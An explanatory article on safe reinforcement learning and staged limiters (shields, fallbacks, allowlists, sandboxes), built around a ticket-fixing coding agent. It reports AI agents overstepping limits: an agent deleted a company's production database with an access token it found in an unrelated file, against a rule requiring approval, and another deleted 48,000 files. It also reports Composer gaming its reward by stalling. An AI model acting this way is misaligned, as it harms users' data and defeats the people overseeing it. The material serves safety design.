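# Loosening the limits on a learning agent in stages

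## What a limiter is and why it has to change as the agent learns

A limiter is anything outside a learning agent's own decision rule that blocks, replaces or undoes some of the agent's actions. Examples include a list of banned commands, a rule that an engineer must approve each change before it goes live, and a controller that takes over a drone when it comes close to stalling. Designers put limiters around systems that learn by acting because these systems make mistakes as they learn, and some of those mistakes do irreversible harm. One approach is to start the agent under strict limits and loosen them as it proves reliable.

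### Learning by trial and error

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions and changes its behaviour based on their results. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such agents. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward. Over time, it adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to discover which ones earn reward by trying them (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

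To collect reward, the agent should repeat what has worked before, but to find out what works, it has to explore by taking actions it has never taken. Where chance affects the result, it must take an action many times before it can reliably estimate the action's worth. This is merely slow for most actions, but it is a serious problem when an action can wreck something, because an agent that doesn't already know of the danger learns of it by causing the damage. In robotics, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), unsafe exploration can damage objects or the robot itself before a reliable policy emerges.

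Software agents face the same problem. One example is an agent that fixes a company's tickets, which are bug reports or small requests from staff or customers. The agent reads the ticket, changes code or a system, and learns from whether the fix held. Its actions fall into four classes.

| Class of action | Time to undo a mistake | Who feels the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Editing its own branch (a separate copy of the code) | Minutes | Nobody else |
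| Changing shared test systems | Up to a day | Colleagues who test there |
| Changing production (the live service) | Varies, but always possible | Users, until someone reverses the change |
| Deleting data that has no backup | Never | Whoever needed the data |

A single ticket can lead the agent to do any of these. If a disk is full, deleting an old database table will clear the alert as reliably as a careful fix, and it will earn the same reward if the reward depends only on whether the alert stops.

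Companies already train coding agents on live work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the coding company Cursor trains its agent Composer. The company gives users a version of the model, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours.

### Reward, cost and the safety budget

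Researchers usually keep harm separate from reward. Each action carries a safety cost, which is zero if the action is harmless. Over one episode, meaning one complete run at a task (here, one ticket), the rewards add up to a total R and the costs to a total C. The designer sets a safety budget d. The agent then has to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is no greater than d:

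maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

E is the expected value, or average over many episodes. A task with such a constraint is called a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this version among the most popular, partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so existing methods carry over easily. A standard method subtracts a penalty, λ × (E[C] − d), from the expected reward and raises the weight λ whenever the average cost exceeds the budget d.

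In a chemical plant, the designer might attach a cost to every entry into a dangerous temperature range. As *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out, a constraint on that cost limits only its average over many episodes, so it does not forbid any single violation.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give a numerical example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. The cost budget is 25. Out of 100 episodes, 90 cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each, so the average is 10, well within budget, even though one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The ticket-fixing agent could do far worse on the same average. Suppose the company measures cost in hours of repair work and counts the loss of its customer records as 10,000 hours. An agent that destroys those records once in a thousand tickets, and otherwise causes no trouble, also has an average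 cost of 10.

| Behaviour | Average cost | Average of the worst tenth | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket costs 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One ticket in ten costs 100, the rest nothing | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| One ticket in a thousand costs 10,000, the rest nothing | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

The λ penalty is the same for all of these because it depends only on the average. Tetteh and Fleming therefore also measure the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, which statisticians call conditional value at risk. This measure reveals the agent that goes wrong on one ticket in ten, but it does not distinguish that agent from the one that destroys the customer records, because 10,000 hours averaged over the worst hundred tickets in a thousand is also 100 hours per ticket.

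Trained agents show the same gap between the average and the tail. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25, and the worst tenth of episodes came to between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the algorithms also exceeded the budget on average. On one task, the constrained policy optimisation algorithm kept its average down to 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139, and it earned only about a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms did. With stricter constraints, the navigation agents' reward collapsed before their worst tenth came within budget. On two simulated locomotion tasks, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept the reward.

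Reward matters in these comparisons because an agent can always meet a safety budget by doing nothing. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to do something similar. It put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. They changed the reward to stop this.

A designer who cannot accept the occasional disaster needs a different constraint. Wachi and colleagues set out several, which in simplified notation include:

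- P(C ≤ d) = 1. The total cost stays within the budget on every run, with probability 1.
- P(cost of this step ≤ d) = 1, at every step. The limit applies to each action separately, so the agent cannot save up its allowance and spend it all at once.
- P(the agent ever enters an unsafe state) ≤ d. This is a chance constraint, with d now a small probability such as one in a hundred.

The agent that destroys customer records once in a thousand tickets satisfies the average constraint with d = 25 and a chance constraint of one in a hundred, but it fails the every-run constraint.

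An average constraint can partly substitute for a stricter one if the budget is small enough. The probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. So if each irreversible deletion counts as 1 and the budget is 0.001 per ticket, at most one ticket in a thousand can involve such a deletion. Even that may be too many, since at 200 tickets a week it allows one loss of data about every five weeks.

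### Safety after learning and safety while learning

Each of these constraints describes a single policy, but an agent goes through many policies as it learns. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as covering safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which includes two different requirements. Safety after learning requires only that the finished policy respect the constraint, even though the agent may have broken it thousands of times during training. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, note that a number of methods for the constrained problem work this way. Safety during learning requires every intermediate policy to be safe too. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*,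 treat this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

The difference hardly matters where a good simulator exists, because the agent can make its mistakes in simulation. Good simulators are rare in robotics and driving. Software is easier to simulate, but the person directing a coding agent is also part of its environment. Jackson and colleagues say that this person is much harder to simulate than the agent's computer, which is one reason they train on real users.

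Safety while learning is also harder to achieve because the constraint concerns the effects of the agent's actions, which the agent does not know yet. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration is almost impossible without prior knowledge of the environment, since the agent can only find out which actions lead to harm by taking them. Somebody has to supply that knowledge from outside. For example, the company's engineers already know that a deleted table with no backup cannot be recovered, so the agent does not need to learn this by deleting one.

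### Limiters, stages and gates

A limiter uses that outside knowledge to constrain the agent. In a common design, the shield, the policy proposes an action and the limiter checks it against the current situation before it is carried out. If the action is safe enough, it goes ahead. If not, a fallback takes over, which may be a harmless substitute action or a separate controller that steers back to safety. Each time the limiter overrides the agent is called an intervention. A shield can stop the first attempt at a harmful action, whereas a cost penalty makes the action less likely only after the agent has taken it and been penalized.

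A built-in protection is a limiter that people write in advance. For the ticket-fixing agent, it might be a database account without the right to delete, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), or a prompt for an engineer's approval. Such protections work from the first day and need no training data. But Yang and colleagues observe that human-designed constraints tend to leave the agent an unreasonably small region to work in. For example, a ban on all deletions also stops the agent from deleting its own temporary files.

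A learned limiter learns from data what is dangerous. One design trains a neural network on past records to estimate the boundary of the safe region, and hands control to a recovery policy when the agent gets too close to it. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but it depends on how well the records cover the dangerous cases. Yang and colleagues warn that such data are often scarce in safety-critical work.

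Both kinds of limiter can change over time. A stage is a period during which one fixed set of limits applies, and a gate is the test the agent must pass before the next, looser stage begins. The ticket-fixing agent might be allowed to edit only its own branch in the first stage. To pass the gate, it would need a certain record of sound fixes before it could access the shared test systems.

### Why one fixed limit fits badly

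Turchetta and colleagues explain the case for stages with a child learning to ride a bicycle, a picture that also motivates their experiments with simulated learners. At first the bicycle has training wheels. Later an adult follows behind, ready to catch the child. Then the child rides freely but wears elbow and knee pads, and finally rides as adults do. Each step depends on how well the child has ridden under the protection of the moment. (The pads are a slightly odd member of the series, since they do not prevent a fall and only make it cheaper. Backups do the same for a software agent.)

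Suppose the parents had to choose one arrangement and keep it. With pads alone, a beginner will fall repeatedly, perhaps into traffic. Training wheels keep a beginner upright but hinder a child who is ready to balance. Keeping a hand on standby takes an adult's time for as long as it lasts. No single arrangement suits the child both as a beginner and later as a competent rider.

Training wheels can also slow learning. *Learning to Cycle* (Mercê, Catela and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 50 children who could not yet ride. One group spent six sessions on bicycles with training wheels, and the other spent them on balance bikes, which have no pedals, so the child pushes along with both feet and can put them down at any time. Both groups then had four sessions on ordinary bicycles. After the first of these, 68% of the balance-bike group could ride independently, against 16% of the training-wheels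 group. By the end, the figures were 100% and 77%. The researchers' explanation is that training wheels remove the need to balance, so the child does not practise it. The study is small and concerns children, but a limiter can have the same effect on a software agent. If an engineer rewrites every production change before it goes live, the agent may get very little practice at making good ones.

In reinforcement learning the idea goes back at least to *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem* (Randløv, 2000), in which a simulated learner started with training wheels that were gradually removed. In *Shaping in Practice*, Heim, Ruppert and colleagues (2017) tried it on a real robot leg that was learning to hop. They cut the robot's weight to 69% of normal for a beginner setting and 84% for an intermediate one. At the lightest weight, 46% of the possible policy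 settings earned some reward for the robot to learn from, compared with 25% at the intermediate weight and 20% at full weight. The best policy for the beginner setting was only just inside the region that worked at full weight, so going straight to full weight could easily have left the robot with nothing to learn from. The intermediate setting reduced that risk. Heim and colleagues changed the robot's body and did not override its actions, so their method is not strictly a limiter, but the lesson about the size of the steps applies to limiters too.

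Experiments have given mixed results on how tight the limits on exploration should be. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an air-hockey robot with looser limits learned faster and scored more often, though its quicker movements could cause small violations. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), by contrast, a limiter with extra-cautious boundaries let the agent learn faster than a shield with perfect information about the danger, probably because the agent had less to explore. The limiter intervened often early in training and much less later. One rival method eventually earned more reward, but it violated the constraints during training. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but both results are compatible with limits that start tight and loosen later.

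Restricting the ticket-fixing agent to its own branch would be sensible in the first week, because if it had free access to production, its early mistakes would affect users. After a year of sound work, the same restriction would be wasteful, because every ticket that needed a production change would still be waiting for a person. But the engineers can keep the ban on deleting data without a backup indefinitely, since the agent could learn little from such a deletion that they could not have told it beforehand.

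## Deciding which mistakes to allow and blocking the rest

On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Farrant (2026) reported for Euronews, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

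Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, and describes what happened in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, and the volume had the same name in staging and in production.

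Crane had written safety rules into the project's configuration, including one that prohibited running destructive commands without the user's approval. Such a rule is part of the text that the agent works from. Nothing outside the agent enforces it, so it is not a limiter.

Railway would have refused the deletion if the token in that file had covered only staging. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company already offered tokens limited to a single project and environment. A sandbox that kept the file out of the agent's reach would also have prevented the deletion. Giving the agent its own narrow token would not have been enough if the broad one had stayed on the disk.

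A delay would have made the mistake easy to undo. Railway's dashboard kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted them at once. PocketOS's latest backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy elsewhere was three months old, according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds AI agent deletes company database*. Railway eventually recovered all the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

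### Sorting the mistakes

The first design step is to list the mistakes the agent could make and decide which to allow. The decision depends on whether someone can undo the mistake, how much harm it does in the meantime, how soon someone notices it, and how often the agent could repeat it before then.

For software agents, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action, each with a default policy.

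| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to reach an acceptable state | Ask, or draw on an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
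| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act alone |

R1 applies only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer therefore belongs in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored copy.

Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures and found that some destroy other people's work. In one test, the agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Undoing the agent's edit by restoring the saved original erased the colleague's edit every time. A procedure that removed only the agent's change kept the colleague's edit, and where both had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another test, the agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but it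 returned the database to its original state, so a check that only compared the database before and after would have passed.

Sorting the mistakes involves a lot of judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, and one of them reviewed a sample with AI help. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were less severe. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An engineer can settle some of these questions by testing the undo procedure on the company's own systems, including after a colleague has made a later change.

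Reinforcement learning researchers often treat reversibility as a matter of degree. *POLAR* (2026) describes a 2017 method that learns to estimate how well an agent can return to its starting state, and 2021 methods that learn which events tend to come before others or how risky it is to be near a danger zone. These estimates need data, so they help little in setting a new agent's first limits. Undo mechanisms are rare in research on language-model agents. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how such agents store memory and state, only 27 of 435 works offer any form of rollback. Fewer still can reverse an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

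An action that someone can undo may still do serious harm. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers spent more than a day without their booking records. The designers therefore need to put a cost on the harm that accumulates before recovery, and a rough estimate is:

harm ≈ mistakes per day × days until someone notices × cost of each mistake

The ticket-fixing agent handles 200 tickets a week, or 40 per working day. Suppose that on one ticket in 20 it leaves a wrong setting on the shared test systems, which is two mistakes a day. A colleague notices within half a day, so about one mistake builds up, and repairing it takes three hours. Suppose also that on one ticket in 200, or once a week, the agent introduces a rounding error into customers' invoices. Nobody notices until the accounts close four weeks later. By then there are four errors, and each takes ten hours to correct. The invoice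 mistake is ten times rarer, but it leads to 40 hours of repairs, compared with about three for the wrong settings.

Whether an undo procedure helps also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If the agent deletes a table at six on Friday evening and the first person to need it arrives at nine on Monday, 63 hours have passed, and a 48-hour grace period to restore it has already run out.

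Software agents can also repeat a mistake within a single run, faster than anyone can react. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person who took 30 seconds to notice and stop the agent would lose about 14,000 files. A cap of, say, ten deletions a minute would reduce the loss to five files.

### Choosing where mistakes may happen

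The second step is to decide where the agent may make mistakes. A deletion that would be a disaster in production does no harm in a simulator, or in a sandbox with a copy of the data. If the agent has such a place to practise, it may be better to start with loose limits there and tighten them before the agent does real work.

*Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2024) studies this arrangement. Its example is rescue workers who can survive for only three minutes in freezing water during a real operation, but can train in warmer water with a limit of 15 minutes. The agent faces the same problem in training and in deployment, with a limit on expected cost of d_t in training and d_d in deployment, where d_d is no higher than d_t. In a simulator, d_t can be infinite. The aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward within d_d, and costs during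 training matter only if they exceed d_t.

Their method, CLiC (short for Cost-Limit Curriculum), starts at the training limit and lowers it step by step. With a linear schedule over B training episodes, the limit in episode b is:

limit = (b/B) × d_d + (1 − b/B) × d_t

This gives the rescue workers a limit of nine minutes at the halfway point. The average limit is also nine minutes, so the schedule allows about 900 minutes in the water over 100 exercises. For one algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), Shperberg and colleagues prove a bound of this form on the total harm during training, with an extra term for how far CPO can overshoot its limit at each update. Such a bound is useful when training does a small amount of harm.

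A small grid world shows why a loose start can help. The agent has to reach a goal across a river five tiles wide, and it may enter at most five river tiles, so it must cross in a straight line. Under this strict limit, agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian (which uses the λ penalty) didn't find the crossing and learned to stay where they were. With CLiC added, both algorithms produced agents that crossed.

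In a second grid, the agent may enter only one river tile, but there is a dry route around the water. Both algorithms found the dry route when they trained under this strict limit from the beginning. With any of the fixed CLiC schedules, which start with a looser limit, they ended up with a policy that broke the strict one, probably because the agent learned to wade while wading was allowed and then kept doing it.

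Shperberg and colleagues address this with a dynamic schedule, which lowers the limit only once the agent's average reward and cost have settled and the cost is within the current limit. If the agent settles on a policy whose cost is too high, the schedule adds random noise to its actions to move it off that policy. With this schedule, both algorithms found the dry route.

The larger experiments used a simulated car-like robot that had to push a box, reach a goal or press a button among many hazards. Each run lasted ten million steps, with looser limits for the first 95% and the strict limit for the rest. The table gives the increase in reward over the same algorithm trained under the strict limit throughout, as a range across the three tasks.

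| Schedule | Gain with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain with CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Dynamic | 40–900% | 15–80% |

Gains of several hundred per cent probably mean that the strictly trained robot earned very little on some tasks. The curriculum also did not make an unreliable algorithm stay within the limit. CPO often exceeded the final limit with or without CLiC, while PPO-Lagrangian met it in both cases.

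*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a stricter rule, under which an episode earns reward only if its total cost stays within budget. An untrained agent almost never stays within budget, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The method finds the tightest budget at which the current policy still earns a chosen minimum reward, trains at that budget, and repeats the search as the agent improves. The paper uses this method to teach language models to solve mathematics problems with fewer words of reasoning. On one sample problem, an explanation of several sentences shrank to a single line of arithmetic with the correct answer. Starting with a loose budget suits this task because overlong answers during training harm nobody.

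Which direction to choose depends on how much damage a violation does while the agent is learning. If it does almost none, as in a simulator or a sealed sandbox, the limits can start loose and tighten later. If the agent learns on live systems, the limits have to be strict at first. Many projects can use both approaches. The ticket-fixing agent could practise deletions on a copied database until it reliably avoids the harmful ones, then start work on the real systems under tight limits that loosen as it shows it can work safely.

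Letting an agent make mistakes in a practice area only works if mistakes there really are harmless. The PocketOS agent was working in staging, where mistakes were supposed to do little damage, but it could reach production from there.

### Building a shield

Once the designers know which mistakes to block, one option for robots and simulated agents is a limiter called a shield, which is computed from a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a toolkit for building shields.

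The designer first writes a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. The model needs only the details that affect safety. For example, a model for avoiding a cliff needs the agent's position and how slippery the ground is, but not the colour of the walls.

The toolkit then computes a risk for every action a in every situation s:

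risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

The sum runs over the situations s′ that could come next. V(s′) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe situation from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. So the risk of an action includes both immediate harm and the danger of ending up where later harm is hard to avoid.

Finally, the designer sets a risk threshold, and the shield applies a mask that hides every action above it from the agent. If every action in a situation is too risky, the shield permits only the least risky one. The toolkit can instead leave every action visible and replace a dangerous choice after the agent makes it. This works with any learning algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns.

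To see what the threshold does, suppose the agent is on a wide, slippery slope above a pool of lava. Whatever it tries to do, there is a 0.1 chance that it slides one row towards the lava instead. Under the safest policy, which is to keep stepping away, the probability of ever reaching the lava from row k is (1/9)^k.

| Row (1 is next to the lava) | Risk of walking along the row | Risk of stepping away | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 |
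|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | Both too risky | Both too risky |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.012 | Both too risky | Both too risky |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | Both allowed | Both too risky |
| 4 | 0.00027 | 0.00015 | Both allowed | Both allowed |

With a threshold of 0.01, the agent can walk freely from row 3 outwards. With 0.001, it has to stay one row further from the lava. In rows nearer the lava, the shield only lets it step away.

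But the threshold applies to each action separately, so small risks add up. Each step in row 3 adds about 0.0011 to the probability of ending in the lava. An agent that takes 100 such steps has roughly a one in ten chance of ending there, even though the shield approved every step. A designer who wants to limit the risk over a whole episode has to set the threshold per action much lower.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a similar grid world with a 0.1 chance of slipping. With either threshold, the agent earned high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In another grid world, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent.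 The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded agent never learned to evade the opponent and its reward stayed low.

These results depend on a correct model. In the toolkit's grid worlds, the software generates the model from the environment, so the two always match. Elsewhere, someone has to write the model by hand, which takes effort and expertise. If the model leaves out a route to harm, the shield will assign zero risk to a dangerous action. The toolkit also has to list every situation, which restricts it to small problems. Nobody could list every state of a company's software, although a shield might suit a narrow part of it, such as the order of steps in a deployment.

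### Switching to a trusted fallback

A designer who cannot model everything the agent might do may still be able to build a simple controller that reliably restores safety. The Simplex architecture uses such a controller as a fallback. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller, here a neural network, normally runs the system. When the system gets close to a state from which it could not recover, a monitor hands control to a simpler safe controller.

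They first tried this on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Before the experiment, they estimated the region of states from which the safe controller can bring the pendulum back to balance. The monitor reduces the angles and speeds to one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of that region. When the number reaches 1, the safe controller takes over and keeps control until the number falls to 0.1. The gap between these two thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth. When the researchers gave the pendulum a push that the neural network could not handle, the safe controller brought it back near balance and then returned control to the network.

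The second test used a rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. After a stop, a person had to confirm before the neural network could drive again. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between readings from the laser sensor.

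The monitor needs an advance estimate of the region of states from which the fallback can recover. If the estimated region is too large, the monitor will hand over control too late, and if it is too small, the fallback will take over unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size of the region engineers can certify limits how freely the main controller can operate, and proposes switching between several fallbacks to widen that region.

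The monitor can also be too slow, since a single bad command might carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee would require the monitor to predict one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious. The problem never arose in their experiments.

The safety argument is also weaker when it relies on the agent's own behaviour. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the argument should rest on the limiter alone, so that engineers can retrain or replace the agent without repeating it. The rover did not fully meet this standard. Its corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the safety zones at its sides small to avoid needless stops. They considered this acceptable because the neural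 network could not command more than 1 metre per second. They then simulated an attack that doubled the network's commanded speed. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without stopping, but the speed limit that had justified the small side zones no longer held.

For a software agent, the fallback might restore the previous version of a program or stop work and pass the ticket to a person. This fallback, too, can recover from only some states. Waghmare and Sufi found that a standard command for undoing a commit (a saved set of code changes) worked in ordinary cases. If the commit completed a merge of two branches, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress. An engineer who relies on this fallback has to check for a pending merge before the agent commits.

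### Allowlists and sandboxes

An allowlist specifies the actions that an agent may take and blocks everything else. It needs no model of the environment, but its author must know what each listed action can do. It is safer than a list of banned actions, which lets through any harmful action its author forgot to ban.

The entries still need care. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend listing narrow forms of a command that someone has shown to be safe, and treating any unrecognised command as irreversible. Whoever writes the entries also cannot just copy the labels that tool makers supply. Of 481 tools with such labels, 20 had labels that would have let them run without approval, even though Waghmare and Sufi's draft classes required it.

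Reading can also be dangerous in combination with other actions, because an agent that has read private data can leak it through a request to a website. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent, and looked at 29 cases where they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval only before changes to data would have caught 18 of them. Also requiring it before the agent contacted an unlisted address after reading data would have caught all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, this addition raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. Because this was a replay, it does not show whether people would have refused the harmful requests.

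A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. It may hold a copy of the code and some invented data, with no connection to the live system. The agent can then run commands that nobody has approved in advance, because any damage stays inside. This only works if the designer finds and blocks every way out, including network connections, shared storage and forgotten access tokens.

Abdelwahab describes how Railway's newer connection for agents combines these protections. The user chooses which projects the agent can access, the tokens expire quickly and are not stored on disk, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted tool badly, for example by releasing a broken version of a program.

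### Protections for the ticket-fixing agent

The company can now give each of the agent's four classes of action its own protection.

| Class of action | Mistakes allowed? | First protection |
|---|---|---|
| Editing its own branch | Yes | A sandbox with a copy of the code, no access to live systems, and an allowlist of network addresses |
| Changing shared test systems | Yes, at a limited rate | A token for the test environment only, an allowlist of commands, and a snapshot before each change |
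| Changing production | Only small ones that someone will notice quickly | An engineer's approval, then a gradual release with automatic return to the previous version |
| Deleting data that has no backup | No | A database account without the right to delete |

The engineers can let the agent experiment freely on its own branch and delete its own temporary files. The sandbox should not hold credentials for anything else, even ones the agent has no reason to use.

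On the shared test systems, the automatic undo should run only if nobody else has changed the same system since the snapshot. Otherwise it could erase a colleague's work, so a person should decide what to keep. A cap on changes per hour limits how far a repeated mistake can spread before someone notices.

In production, the approval prompt depends on an engineer spotting the problem, and engineers sometimes miss it. The gradual release adds a second check by serving the new version to a small share of users first and returning to the old version if errors rise. This protects against crashes but not against the rounding error in the invoices, which raises no alarm and stays in the records after the rollback. Billing changes therefore need a separate check, such as comparing a sample of invoices each day with independently calculated totals.

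If data has no backup, the company can first try to make one on a separate system and test that the data can be restored from it. If a ticket then calls for a deletion, an engineer can carry it out after a delay longer than it might take anyone to miss the data. For a table that staff use only in monthly reports, 48 hours would be too short, and 35 days would be more sensible.

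## Making sure the agent learns from mistakes that were stopped

A database account without permission to delete will stop the ticket-fixing agent from destroying a table, but the agent may still try. Whether it learns from the attempt depends on what happens after the refusal and what goes into its training data.

### How a limiter can remove the lesson

Suppose a disk fills up and the agent can delete an old table that has no backup, delete temporary files, or close the ticket without doing anything. Clearing the alert earns a reward of 1, and losing data brings a penalty of 10. If the agent proposes deleting the table, the company's shield silently deletes temporary files instead, and training credits the reward to the action the agent proposed.

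| Proposed action | Reward with no shield | Reward with a silent swap | Reward with a swap and a charge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the table | −9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Delete temporary files | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close the ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the shield, the agent would lose a table and learn to avoid that action, but the silent swap teaches it to propose the deletion more often. If it starts by choosing each of the three responses a third of the time, its average reward is 2/3. Proposing to delete the table earns more than that, so training makes the proposal more likely. On average, the agent ends up proposing the deletion half the time and the harmless fix the other half. Both earn the same reward, so training no longer favors either.

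This does no harm while the shield works. But with ten full-disk tickets a week, the agent would propose five deletions, and a shield that misses one in a hundred would let one through about every 20 weeks. If the company removed the shield, the agent would delete about five tables in the first week.

Robots have the same problem with actions that vary by degree. Many use a safety filter, which replaces a dangerous action with the closest safe one. If the safe speed is 10 km/h, the filter turns proposals of 12, 15 and 30 into 10, and all three earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The critic, the part of the learning algorithm that estimates how good each action is, gives all three proposals the same value, so the agent gets no signal to slow down. In the paper's example of a simulated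 four-rotor drone, the policy's proposals never reached the safe region, and even the corrected action was not the best safe one. The effect is strongest when the critic's estimates are perfect. In practice, errors in the estimates can give the proposals different values, which the agent can learn from, and filtered agents often learn well anyway.

An agent that is free to make a mistake doesn't always learn the right lesson from it either. It may keep repeating the mistake, as the unshielded agent did in Pranger and Könighofer's lava grid world, or it may become too cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey describe a robot that has to reach treasure near a volcanic crater. The shortest route takes four moves but passes right beside the crater, while a detour takes eight. A robot that falls into the crater may give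 up on the short route and settle for the detour. A shield that blocks only the fatal step lets the robot find the short route, but the resulting policy is not safe without the shield.

### Putting the lesson back

A common remedy is to penalize the agent for each intervention. In the table above, a penalty of 0.5 is enough to make the harmless fix the best choice. But proposing the deletion still earns more reward than closing the ticket, so an agent that has not yet discovered the temporary files will keep proposing it. A penalty of 2 would prevent this, but the same agent might then learn to close every full-disk ticket without doing anything.

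For robots, the charge usually grows with the size of the correction:

charge = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w = 0.01 and a safe speed of 10, a proposal of 12 gets a penalty of 0.04 and a proposal of 30 gets a penalty of 4. The agent can now distinguish the two and improve by moving its proposals towards the limit. Markgraf and colleagues found that such a penalty clearly helped one standard algorithm on two balancing tasks, but slightly hurt it on a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles.

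*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested different weights on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would have broken the limits. The filter predicted the drone's motion 20 steps ahead and corrected unsafe commands. The table shows how closely the drone followed the path, scored out of 250.

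| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no charge | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 |

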